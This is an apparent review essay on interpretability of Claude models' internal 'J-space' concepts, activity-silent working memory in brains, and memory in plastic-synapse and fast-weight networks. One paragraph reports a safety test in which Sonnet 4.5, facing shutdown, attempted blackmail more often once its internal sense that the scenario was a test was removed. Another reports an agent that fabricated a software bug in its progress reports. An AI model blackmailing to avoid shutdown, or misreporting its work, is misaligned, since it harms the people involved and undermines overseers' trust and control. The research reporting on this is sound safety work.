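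Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate words. If the intermediate swaps had worked only because the J-lens vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the comparison between the J-space component and the remainder. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average across all concepts. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance. The table shows how often a swap succeeded in this test and in the earlier one, where the model named an item it had thought of. For the last column, the researchers swapped the remainder but kept the relevant J-space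 coordinates at their original values.

| Part swapped | Pure J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (new item in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions (new answer first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder had a considerable effect on two-step questions, and the clamp removed most of that effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder acts by changing the J-space in later layers. This is plausible, but the clamp also keeps the original concept in place, and that concept still favours the original answer. The test therefore shows that the J-space usually determines the answer when the two parts conflict, but not what the remainder could do if the J-space were neutral.

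While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's rankings in that order. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step's result 63 replaced, so the model was calculating with the number and not just repeating it. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

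The model can use the same word in several calculations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly. But of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. The normal-strength successes included 42 of the 48 country swaps and none of the 48 number swaps. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

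Words that a model represents internally without writing them can also affect its behavior. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

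### Removing the most active words

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would disrupt internal reasoning rather than the output. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, but the method removes only ten vectors at a time, and about 25 are typically active.

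When the intervention covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because the written steps partly substituted for the J-space.

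This pattern fits a division between flexible reasoning and routine processing, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Almost any moderate damage may impair writing a sonnet more than choosing between a few options. A more informative test is therefore to make the same targeted change in several tasks that depend on the same fact.

In one such experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given eight passages in languages that the text never named. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Before the swap, "Spanish" had been in the J-space in both cases, so the model does not seem to need the word there to write in the language. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of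 the question, so the model still had access to the unaltered Spanish text before it.

They made a similar change at every token in an experiment on line length. When Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many characters a line contained, number words appeared in the J-space, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it continued the text instead, it broke the lines in the right places with no number words in the J-space. The swap did not affect these line breaks, but there was little to swap. The experiment shows that the model can use a count without putting it into the J-space, and can bring it there when a question requires it.

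### How many concepts fit

Twenty-five active J-lens vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since "orange", "lemon" and "fruit" may all reflect a single topic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked, after each word, which list words ranked in the lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. The number stayed the same as the model read more of the list.

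By contrast, when the words in a list all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. It had apparently represented the category through its members. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also argue that the figure of 25 overstates the number of ideas, because several vectors may describe facets of the same object or scene.

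### How much follows from the method

J-lens vectors are by definition directions with a large average effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that moving along them changes the output more than moving equally far along what remains after their removal. MLPs in the middle layers also amplify J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. This helps explain how a small component can have a large effect, much as large weights can compensate for a weak signal. But this finding calls for the same caution. If a direction's effect reaches the output, later layers probably transmit that direction strongly, so the lens would tend to select such directions anyway.

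Other results do not follow from how the vectors are constructed. By definition, the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", but it need not determine the model's answer about the number of legs. The definition also does not imply that replacing the vector for "France" should correctly change the model's answers about capitals and continents.

A training experiment also supports the idea that the words a model is disposed to say affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on its replies about ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dishonesty of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 words connected with ethics and reflection from the J-space raised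 the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

A more practical weakness is that the lens can only show single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". On two-step questions, both readouts and swaps became much less reliable when the intermediate concept took several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a template lens, which uses linear discriminant analysis to distinguish activations just before a given word from those just before other words. It worked about equally well for short and long words, and replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

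The readout is also only a list, so one containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. J-lens vectors overlap, so the same activation can have several sparse descriptions of similar quality. Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot examine the way Anthropic can. Anthropic has released its code and prompts, and the website Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the preface to the collection that includes Dehaene and Naccache's commentary.

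## How does the brain keep a memory when neurons are not firing steadily?

A language model instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence can attend to that instruction again at every token. But once a light has flashed and gone, a person can remember its position only by using working memory, the ability to keep and manipulate information for a few seconds. Neuroscientists long thought that working memory depends on neurons that fire throughout that time. Many now think that temporary changes to synapses, the connections between neurons, can hold some of the information instead. The evidence is hard to interpret because in most experiments researchers infer that a memory is stored without firing when they cannot decode it from neural activity, and decoding can also fail because the signal is weak.

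### Persistent activity

In a typical experiment, a monkey looks at the centre of a screen while a cue flashes at one of eight places around it. After a delay of a second or more, the monkey has to move its eyes to where the cue was. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard account of how the brain holds this memory to work in the 1970s, which found neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex that kept firing through the delay. Researchers call this persistent activity. Later studies showed that many of these neurons fire only for particular cues, so their activity indicates what the monkey is remembering.

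The usual explanation is that neurons with the same preferred cue excite one another, which keeps them active once the cue has activated them. Barak and Tsodyks (2007), in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, describe the resulting states as attractors, which are patterns that a network settles into and maintains. Human recordings also fit this account. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* covers 902 neurons recorded during a memory task in patients with electrodes in their brains. Some were concept cells, which respond to one particular person or thing, and they stayed active while the patient kept the matching picture in mind.

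Researchers usually average a neuron's firing over many trials, which can make brief bursts look like steady activity. Suppose a neuron fires for 300 ms at a random time in each 1,500 ms delay and is silent for the rest. Its average firing rate over many trials is roughly flat, at about a fifth of its rate during a burst.

Other findings suggest that a memory can survive without detectable firing. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, cite an experiment in which Watanabe and Funahashi gave monkeys a second task during the delay. The firing specific to the remembered item largely disappeared, but the monkeys still remembered it fairly well, and the firing returned when they attended to the item again. Similarly, when people held several items in memory, brain imaging showed activity patterns for only the item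 they were attending to, but another item became detectable once a cue directed attention to it.

In 2015, Mark Stokes proposed that the brain can hold items in memory in an activity-silent state. In his account, the initial activity an item causes leaves temporary changes in the network. These changes produce no firing of their own, but they alter how the network responds to its next input, and that response reveals the item.

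### Facilitation and depression

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks had already described a mechanism that could keep a memory without steady firing in *Synaptic theory of working memory* (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium enters its outgoing synapses, and some of it stays there for a second or more. This residual calcium makes the next spike release a larger share of the synapse's neurotransmitter, an effect called facilitation. But each spike also uses up some of the neurotransmitter, which weakens the synapse until the supply recovers, an effect called depression.

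Two variables describe the state of a synapse. The release fraction u is the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and x is the share of the full supply that is currently available. They change according to

du/dt = (U − u)/τ_f + U(1 − u)·S(t)

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − u·x·S(t)

where S(t) is a series of very brief pulses, one for each spike. The first term in each equation returns the variable to its resting value, which is U for the release fraction and 1 for the supply. The second term is the effect of a spike. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron is proportional to u·x.

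*Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* (2020) uses a facilitation time constant τ_f of 1.5 seconds, a depression time constant τ_d of 0.2 seconds and a resting release fraction U of 0.2. If no spikes arrive, the extra facilitation decays as

u(t) − U = (u(0) − U)·e^(−t/τ_f)

About 51% of the facilitation (e^(−1/1.5)) remains after one second, and about 14% (e^(−2)) remains after three seconds. Depression fades much faster, with less than 1% of the transmitter shortage left after one second.

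Suppose a neuron fires five spikes so quickly that nothing recovers between them. Each spike closes a fifth of the gap between u and 1, so u rises from 0.2 to 0.74, while x falls to about 0.01. The equations then give:

| Time since the burst | u | x | Strength relative to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.59 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1 second | 0.48 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| 3 seconds | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

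Immediately after the burst, the synapse is very weak because it has hardly any transmitter left. Half a second later, it is nearly three times as strong as it was before the burst, although the neuron has not fired since.

### How an unspecific input brings an item back

In this theory, each item a person can remember corresponds to a group of neurons that are already strongly connected to one another. Facilitation temporarily marks one group as the current memory. It cannot create a new group, because it depends only on whether the sending neuron has fired and strengthens all of that neuron's outgoing synapses alike.

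An input that reaches all groups equally contains no information about the remembered item, but it can reveal the item because the remembered group responds more strongly. Suppose that at rest the connections within each group return 30% of its activity to the group. An input of size 1 then produces a total response of 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …, or about 1.4. One second after the burst, the remembered group's connections are 2.4 times as strong and return 71% of its activity, so the same input produces a response of 3.4, which is 2.4 times the response of the other groups. After three seconds, the remembered group's response is only 18% larger than the others'.

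This calculation leaves out the limits on a neuron's firing. In the full model, the reactivated neurons fire almost together in a brief population burst. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) attributes this burst to depression. The burst raises u again, so a memory can last many times longer than the 1.5-second time constant, as long as each new burst comes before the facilitation has faded.

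Persistent activity and silent storage can occur in the same network. In simulations with 600,000 neurons, *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* varied only the background input to all the neurons. With low input, the network was silent until a signal reactivated the remembered item. With higher input, the neurons representing it burst repeatedly by themselves, and with still higher input they fired persistently.

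A simpler simulation shows that a silent network's later activity can depend on its synapses. In *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026) activated 2% of 2,000 model neurons and gave the network no further input. Activity spread and then died out completely. In some runs it later restarted, and in others it never did. Activity was zero in every run at the first moment of silence, but the state of the synapses at that moment predicted almost perfectly whether activity would return. The network did not store any particular item, so the simulation doesn't show that a specific memory would return.

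Facilitation is well established. Barak and Tsodyks cite recordings showing that connections between prefrontal neurons have varying degrees of both facilitation and depression. It is less certain that the brain uses facilitation to hold working memories.

### Probing the delay with an impulse

Stokes and others compared the problem to sonar, in which a ship sends out a fixed pulse of sound and the crew infers the shape of the sea floor from the echo. In the brain, the pulse is a fixed stimulus, called an impulse or a ping, presented during the delay. If the brain's response differs depending on what the person is remembering, the network must have been in a different state for each memory.

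Wolff and colleagues tried this on 24 people while recording EEG, the voltage at electrodes on the scalp. In each trial, participants saw a striped pattern for 200 ms and had to remember its orientation. On half of the 1,600 trials, a bright bull's-eye they had been told to ignore appeared about 1.2 seconds later. On the other half, the test came then instead, so participants could not relax early in the delay.

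To decode the orientation, the researchers compared the voltages from 17 electrodes at the back of the head with the averages for similar orientations and for orientations at right angles. Their distance measure gave less weight to noisy directions, much as linear discriminant analysis does. They could decode the orientation while the pattern was on the screen and shortly afterwards. Decoding then fell almost to baseline, but it clearly recovered after the bull's-eye. The voltage patterns that then distinguished the orientations differed from those during the original presentation, so the bull's-eye did not simply replay the first response.

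A larger follow-up by Wolff and colleagues in 2017 compared items that participants were attending to, items they would need only later, and items a cue had told them they could forget. According to *Pinging the brain with visual impulses* (Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte, 2021), researchers could robustly decode only the attended items from the EEG voltages before the visual impulse. The impulse made the items needed later decodable too, but not the discarded ones.

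The result for discarded items is hard to reconcile with the synaptic theory. Facilitation depends on past firing, whether or not the item still matters, and with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, about half of it should remain a second later. Barbosa and colleagues point out that existing models do not explain why an impulse would recover only the relevant items.

Instead of a picture, Rose and colleagues (2016) used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil outside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that activates the brain tissue below it. The pulse made unattended items decodable from the EEG. *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) reports that decoding was better when the pulse targeted a region specialised for the type of content the person was remembering than when it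 targeted an unrelated region.

### Silent or only faint?

All these experiments rely on a null result, because researchers call a memory silent if they cannot decode it before the impulse. In 2017, Schneegans and Bays argued that decoding can fail and then succeed again without any latent state. Neurons may keep firing for an unattended item, but too weakly for the measurement to detect.

An impulse could then restore decoding, and make the memory seem to reappear, without changing how it is stored. Suppose a signal that distinguishes two remembered orientations is a tenth as large as the noise on each trial. A decoder gets 54% of trials right, which over 400 trials is not significantly better than chance. If the impulse halves the noise and leaves the signal unchanged, accuracy rises to 58%, which is clearly significant.

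Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the data from 2015 and 2017 and argued that something like this had happened. They examined both the raw voltage and alpha power, the strength of the brain's oscillations at roughly ten cycles per second. Alpha power revealed the unattended orientations throughout the delay, possibly because slow drifts in raw voltage can hide a weak signal, while oscillations are less affected.

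They also used more sensitive methods to look for the items in the voltages. They smoothed the recordings, averaged over time and pooled all the trials. In a separate analysis, they selected the sessions in which decoding had worked well early in the delay.

| Measure before the impulse | Unattended items | Discarded items |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha power | Decodable | Not decodable |
| Voltage, all sessions, last 200 ms | p = 0.06 | p = 0.48 |
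| Voltage, best sessions, whole delay | p = 0.002 | p > 0.45 |
| Voltage, best sessions, last 250 ms | p = 0.039 | p > 0.45 |

The voltage results are not strong by themselves, because the test with all the sessions narrowly missed significance and the others used only selected sessions. But they agree with the alpha results, and only the sessions with a sustained signal showed a recovery after the impulse. This reading also explains why the impulse did not bring back discarded items, which had no ongoing signal to amplify.

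Barbosa and colleagues suggest two ways in which an impulse could improve decoding of an active memory. It could make the EEG less variable from trial to trial, as sensory stimuli often do, or it could strengthen the existing pattern of firing, which happens in attractor networks without any change to the synapses. Variability did fall after the visual impulse. In the 2015 experiment, it was also lower on trials with good decoding than on those with poor decoding, but the 2017 data did not show this relationship.

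Their simulations also favor ongoing activity over silent synaptic storage. In a network with silent storage, an impulse reactivated the memory completely on some trials and not at all on others, which increased variability. In an attractor network with ongoing activity, the impulse reduced variability, as in the EEG data.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for TMS. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the data of Rose and colleagues and found that the magnetic pulse increased variability, as in the simulation of silent storage. TMS can also change how well people remember, whereas visual impulses do not. Barbosa and colleagues therefore accept that TMS may reactivate silent memories, though they warn that small differences in coil position could also increase variability. Their paper is a strong objection to one kind of evidence for silent storage, but they do not reject silent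 storage itself.

### Matching impulses and remembered colours

If an impulse only reduces noise across the whole brain, its visual details should not matter much. Karabay and colleagues tested this with 30 people, who each completed 2,304 trials. Participants remembered the orientation of wide or narrow stripes, and the impulse had wide or narrow rings, though width was irrelevant to the task. Orientation was easier to decode when the rings matched the stripes in width, and people also responded faster when the final test pattern matched the stripes.

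Both kinds of impulse reduced variability and alpha power by about the same amount, and matching impulses did not cause a stronger overall response. General noise reduction therefore cannot fully explain why matching helped. Karabay and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a sound revealed remembered sounds but not remembered pictures. Both results suggest an impulse works by activating the network that holds the memory.

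The results do not show whether that network was silent. A matching impulse could activate facilitated synapses more effectively, but it could equally strengthen the activity of neurons already firing weakly. Karabay and colleagues made their prediction for both cases, so the experiment is evidence against noise reduction as the only explanation, but not against active storage.

*Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing for silence because it measured alpha power as well as voltage. The study used colours rather than orientations because people can remember an orientation as a position in space, and alpha power is sensitive to spatial attention. Thirty participants saw two coloured discs, one after the other, and then a number indicating which colour to report. After another 900 ms, a white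 disc appeared as the impulse.

Shortly after the number appeared, both colours could be decoded from alpha power. In about the last 350 ms before the impulse, only the colour that participants had to report could be decoded from it. The impulse then made both colours decodable from the voltages. The signal for the irrelevant colour was weaker but significant in the main preregistered analysis (p = 0.008). That colour still could not be decoded from alpha power. Participants' answers were also shifted away from the irrelevant colour, which suggests that they had not simply reported or remembered the wrong one.

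This is some of the better evidence for silent storage in humans, because the measure that had revealed the unattended orientations showed no trace of them just before the impulse. But this null result does not prove silence, because the voltages before the impulse did not reveal even the colour that participants were actively remembering. The experiment also contradicts the claim that impulses never reveal discarded items. That claim may always have rested on limited sensitivity. In *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, the first impulse revealed the relevant orientation (p = 0.011) and just failed to reveal the irrelevant one (p = 0.051), but the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.694).

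Some researchers argue that neurons can keep firing for an item in working memory even when it is not guiding behaviour. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* proposes that an unattended item may have its own code, which is as robust as the code for an attended item but does not guide behaviour. It cites an imaging study that decoded unattended items from parts of the parietal and frontal cortex. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* also decoded unattended items. Decoding accuracy for these items was unrelated to performance on the current trial, but it did predict how well people used the same items on other trials in the block.

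### Firing that comes and goes

EEG combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so recordings inside the brain provide a more direct test. Lundqvist and colleagues proposed an intermediate account in which neurons hold a memory through short bursts of firing, and synaptic changes preserve it between bursts. Testing this requires recording many neurons at the same time, because the group's firing still holds the memory if one neuron pauses while others continue. There would be a gap only if the whole group paused together.

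Panichello and colleagues recorded an average of 329 units (single neurons or small clusters) at once in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys. The monkeys had to remember one of eight locations for about 1.5 seconds. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the cued location from the opposite one and tracked its confidence at every moment of each trial.

Averaged over trials, the classifier's performance was above chance throughout the delay, but on single trials its confidence repeatedly dropped to chance and recovered. In 19 of 25 sessions, a two-state model described the confidence values better than a one-state model. On states, when the classifier could identify the location, lasted 192 ms on average, and Off states, when it could not, lasted 146 ms. The average trial contained about 450 ms of On states and 550 ms of Off states, and the rest of the time belonged to neither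 state.

During Off states, average firing returned to its rate before the cue. The cue's location explained 0.7% of the variance in firing, compared with 8.2% in On states. Facilitation could easily outlast these Off states, because with a time constant of 1.5 seconds it would lose only about 9% of its strength in 146 ms.

The researchers then looked for a trace of the memory in functional connections, pairs of neurons in which one tends to fire within 10 ms of the other. The pattern of connections differed between cues more than chance would predict during Off states, but not during On states (p = 0.129). Pairs of neurons that had both responded to a cue were connected during the delay for that cue 2.5 times as often as they would be if response and connection were unrelated.

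These results fit the synaptic theory, but functional connections are only indirect evidence of synaptic changes. Researchers calculate them from spikes, so measuring them requires some firing. Two neurons can also fire close together in time because both receive the same input. Panichello and colleagues had to combine many trials to measure the connections, so their analysis does not show that the connections contain enough information to restore the memory on a single trial.

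Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, reached a different conclusion from similar recordings in two monkeys. They added up the spikes of all the neurons at a site. In one trial with 253 units, the combined firing stayed above its earlier level in 57 of 60 consecutive 50 ms periods, although the firing of single neurons hardly persisted. This happened only for the location that the site preferred. For another location, firing exceeded the earlier level in only one period, so an experiment that didn't cue the preferred location could have missed the persistent activity.

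They also measured the longest gaps between spikes in groups of at least five neurons with the same preferred location. The neurons covered the delay more evenly than chance would predict. If they had tended to fall silent together, the gaps would have been long even in groups with high firing rates. This is good evidence against complete shared silence, but not against the Off states of Panichello and colleagues, in which neurons still fired at their spontaneous rate. The average rate before the cue in those recordings was 5.8 spikes per second, at which five neurons together produce a spike about every 34 ms, so an Off state need not leave a long gap.

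Mozumder and colleagues also found Off states when they used a classifier. In these states, the neurons' tuning depth, the difference between their responses to preferred and other locations, fell by 78%. This is close to what Panichello and colleagues observed. Their drop from 8.2% to 0.7% of the variance corresponds to a loss of roughly 70% in tuning depth, because variance grows with the square of the depth. The two teams therefore disagree more about whether the remaining signal is enough to maintain the memory than about the size of the effect.

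Other brain areas may also keep the memory active while one area is in an Off state. Mozumder and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal and parietal cortex together in seven sessions. Parietal tuning fell by 30% during prefrontal Off states, and prefrontal tuning fell by only 12% during parietal Off states. The lapses are therefore partly coordinated, but the other area keeps most of its signal. They conclude that distributed firing can maintain the memory, but allow that synaptic changes may help during Off states, which were associated with more errors.

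A memory can also stay active while the neurons that carry it change. *A mathematical language for linking fine-scale structure in spikes* describes recordings from a monkey that had to remember one of nine places in a virtual environment for two seconds. Neurons became active one after another for 100–200 ms each, in an order that depended on the place, so the sequence continued even though no neuron fired persistently. Results may also depend on which neurons an electrode reaches. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, compared four prefrontal regions and found the strongest memory signals in ventrolateral neurons whose activity is naturally more stable over time.

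### Traces of items that nobody needs

The case for silent storage is stronger for information that a person or animal is no longer trying to remember. What someone remembers on one trial can bias their answer on the next, an effect called serial bias. Mozumder and colleagues favour persistent activity, but they regard serial bias as a well-established example of an activity-silent mechanism because it occurs even though the firing specific to the old item disappears between trials.

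Barbosa and colleagues also think such leftovers are the best place to look for silent traces, because no active memory should be present to confuse the results. They cite evidence that neurons that have just held an item fire more synchronously between trials, and that TMS in this period affects the bias. A macaque study, *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, found that prefrontal firing reflected the previous trial's stimulus before a new one appeared, stopped reflecting it when the new stimulus came on, and reflected it again later. The study could not rule out that another area had kept the information active in the meantime.

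Impulses can also reveal habits learned over many trials. In *Pinging the brain to reveal the hidden attentional priority map using encephalography*, Duncan, van Moorselaar and Theeuwes (2023) had 24 people search eight locations for a shape that appeared in one of them on 37.5% of trials. People found it about 50 ms faster there. Between searches, the EEG revealed the favoured location only after a bright flash. This information lasts much longer than a working memory, so short-lived facilitation is unlikely to be its only basis, but the result does not show which mechanism stores it.

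None of these experiments directly changed the proposed synaptic store. Mongillo and Tsodyks have since extended their theory with synaptic augmentation, a slower strengthening that could record when each item arrived. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* predicts that blocking augmentation would impair memory for the order and timing of items but not for the items themselves. The theory is not based on specific neural recordings, but testing this prediction would be a stricter test than restored decoding, because general noise reduction gives no reason to expect that pattern of errors.

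## How do artificial networks store and retrieve information outside their current activations?

A program that simulates a network calculates its synaptic strengths, so researchers can read them directly. Nobody can yet measure all the relevant synapses in a monkey that is holding something in memory. In the simulation, researchers can decode a memory from the synaptic strengths, or replace them with those from another trial and check whether the network still performs the memory task correctly. They can inspect fast weights (a matrix that some networks rewrite at every step) and a transformer's key-value cache in the same way.

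| Store | What the network writes | Where it stays | What brings it back | How it fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic synapses | Temporary changes in connection strength | In the connections between units | New input that passes through those connections | Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| Fast weights | Products of pairs of activations | In one matrix of fixed size | A cue that overlaps with a stored vector | By a fixed factor per step |
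| Key-value cache | A key and a value for each token | In a list that grows with the text | A query that matches a stored key | Not at all, until the system deletes the entry |

### Recurrent networks with plastic synapses

A recurrent network receives its own previous activations as part of its input. If its weights stay fixed after training, it can store information about a stimulus only in those activations. Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, trained networks whose connections underwent the facilitation and depression described by Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks. Each network had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units. Half of the units had mainly facilitating connections and half mainly depressing ones. Training penalised high activity, which encouraged the networks to store information with little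 activity where possible.

In the simplest task, a network received a stimulus moving in one of eight directions for 500 ms and, after a one-second delay, classified a test stimulus as moving in the same direction or a different one. An early version of the paper gives results for 20 networks, all more than 97% accurate. At the end of the delay, a linear classifier could decode the first direction perfectly from the synaptic strengths of every network. Decoding from the activations was less than 40% accurate in all 20 networks and no better than chance (12.5%) in 15 of them.

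As with brain recordings, the classifier's failure could mean that the signal in the activations was faint or in the wrong format. Masse and colleagues therefore restarted each trial when the test stimulus appeared, either swapping in activations from a different trial and keeping the synaptic strengths, or swapping in the synaptic strengths and keeping the activations. In 14 of the 15 apparently silent networks, exchanging the activations did not significantly change performance, while exchanging the synaptic strengths reduced it to chance. This is much stronger evidence for silent storage than failed decoding is, because exchanging the activations would have removed any information they held about the stimulus, whatever its format.

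Some networks still solved the task silently with a two-second delay, but none did with a 2.5-second delay. Shortening the two synaptic time constants to 100 and 500 ms also prevented silent storage.

In another task, the networks had to judge whether the test direction was the first direction rotated 90 degrees clockwise. Exchanging either store reduced accuracy in all 20 networks, which shows that they now relied on both. Across the study's tasks, persistent activity was higher when the task required more manipulation.

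It is less clear that the activity performed the rotation. While the first stimulus was present, inhibitory units with depressing connections responded asymmetrically to directions on either side of their preferred direction. By the end of the delay, this asymmetry had mostly disappeared from the activations but remained in the synaptic strengths. These connections could therefore transmit the strongest signal when the test stimulus had the correct rotation. Exchanging their strengths also harmed performance the most. The networks thus seem to have prepared part of the rotation while storing the first stimulus.

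The early version concludes that short-term plasticity cannot support silent manipulation. The published abstract claims more cautiously that persistent activity "naturally emerges" in such tasks. The experiments support the cautious claim better, since a silent solution may exist even if training did not find it.

Orhan and Ma (2019) reached the related conclusion that the code for a memory held in activity depends on both the task and the network. They trained recurrent networks on several short-term memory tasks and found codes ranging from nearly steady activity to sequences in which units become active one after another. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) identifies two ways recurrent connections can produce such sequences. The network can drift slowly through a series of states, or follow a repeating cycle that approximates the required sequence for a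 limited time. In either case, a decoder trained at one moment may fail at another, although the activations still carry the memory. Masse and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new classifier every 10 ms.

### Comparing plastic networks with a monkey

*Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (Kozachkov, Tauber et al., 2022) compared about 2,000 trained networks with recordings from one monkey. The monkey saw an object, waited one to four seconds and then picked the same object from several, with about 99% accuracy. A classifier could identify the object from prefrontal firing for about a second after the object disappeared, but then its accuracy declined towards chance. Another classifier could still distinguish this later firing from firing before the object appeared, so the firing hadn't returned to its earlier state.

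In networks with fixed connections, the object remained easy to decode from the activations throughout the delay. In two kinds of network with plastic connections, decoding from the activations became less accurate, as it had in the monkey, but decoding from the synaptic strengths stayed accurate.

Kozachkov and colleagues call the plastic networks more "brain-like" based on a narrow measure, the correlation between two curves of decoding accuracy over the trial. Networks with quite different mechanisms could score equally well on it. Successful decoding from the synapses also doesn't show that the network depends on them, so the exchange experiments tested that dependence.

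These networks were also not necessarily silent in the strict sense. One kind had facilitating synapses with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, so only 7% of the facilitation would remain after a four-second delay without further activity. The synaptic change caused by a distracting object faded several times more slowly than the synapses' time constant would predict. Kozachkov and colleagues infer that interactions between activations and synapses prolonged this change. The activations may therefore have helped to maintain a memory that the classifier could hardly read from them.

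Plastic networks also tolerated damage better: they still performed well after losing up to half of their connections, while losing 10–20% severely impaired the networks with fixed connections. But the fixed networks were generally more robust to random noise in their activity. Plastic synapses are not the only way to make a memory robust. LSTMs and GRUs, which use learned gates to control what they retain, were the most robust to both damage and noise, though they resembled the monkey less.

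### Fast weights

Plastic synapses of the kind used by Masse and colleagues store only one change per sending unit. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave each pair of units its own temporary connection. At every step, the network updates a matrix A according to

A ← λA + ηhhᵀ

where h is the current vector of activations. The matrix hhᵀ contains the product of every pair of activations, so the update strengthens connections between units that are active together. The decay rate λ determines how quickly old entries fade, and η determines how strongly the network writes new ones. With the usual setting of λ = 0.95, an entry loses half its strength in 13 or 14 steps and 92% in 50 steps.

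To retrieve something, the network multiplies A by its current activations. If A started at zero, this gives

Ah = η Σ λ^(t−τ) h_τ (h_τ · h)

where h_τ is the activation vector at an earlier step τ. Each earlier vector comes back in proportion to its dot product with the current one, discounted for its age. Ba and colleagues point out that this is exactly equivalent to keeping all the earlier vectors and attending to the ones that resemble the current vector. The network adds the result to its normal input and recalculates its activations, sometimes several times, which can make the retrieved vector clearer. It never has to decide when to write or read, since it does both at every step.

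A layer of H units can hold H numbers in its activations, whereas the matrix A has H² entries. For 50 units, that is 50 numbers compared with 2,500. Each memory is itself a vector of 50 numbers, so one could expect the matrix to hold at most 50 memories. Ba and colleagues cite a capacity of about 0.15H binary patterns for Hopfield networks, which store patterns with a similar rule. For 50 units, this is seven or eight patterns.

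Networks were trained on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c" to test the method. The network reads letter-digit pairs, then "??" and one of the letters, and must give the digit paired with that letter (9 in this example). The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 62.1% | 60.2% | 0.3% |
| LSTM | 60.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
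| LSTM with an added associative memory | 60.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
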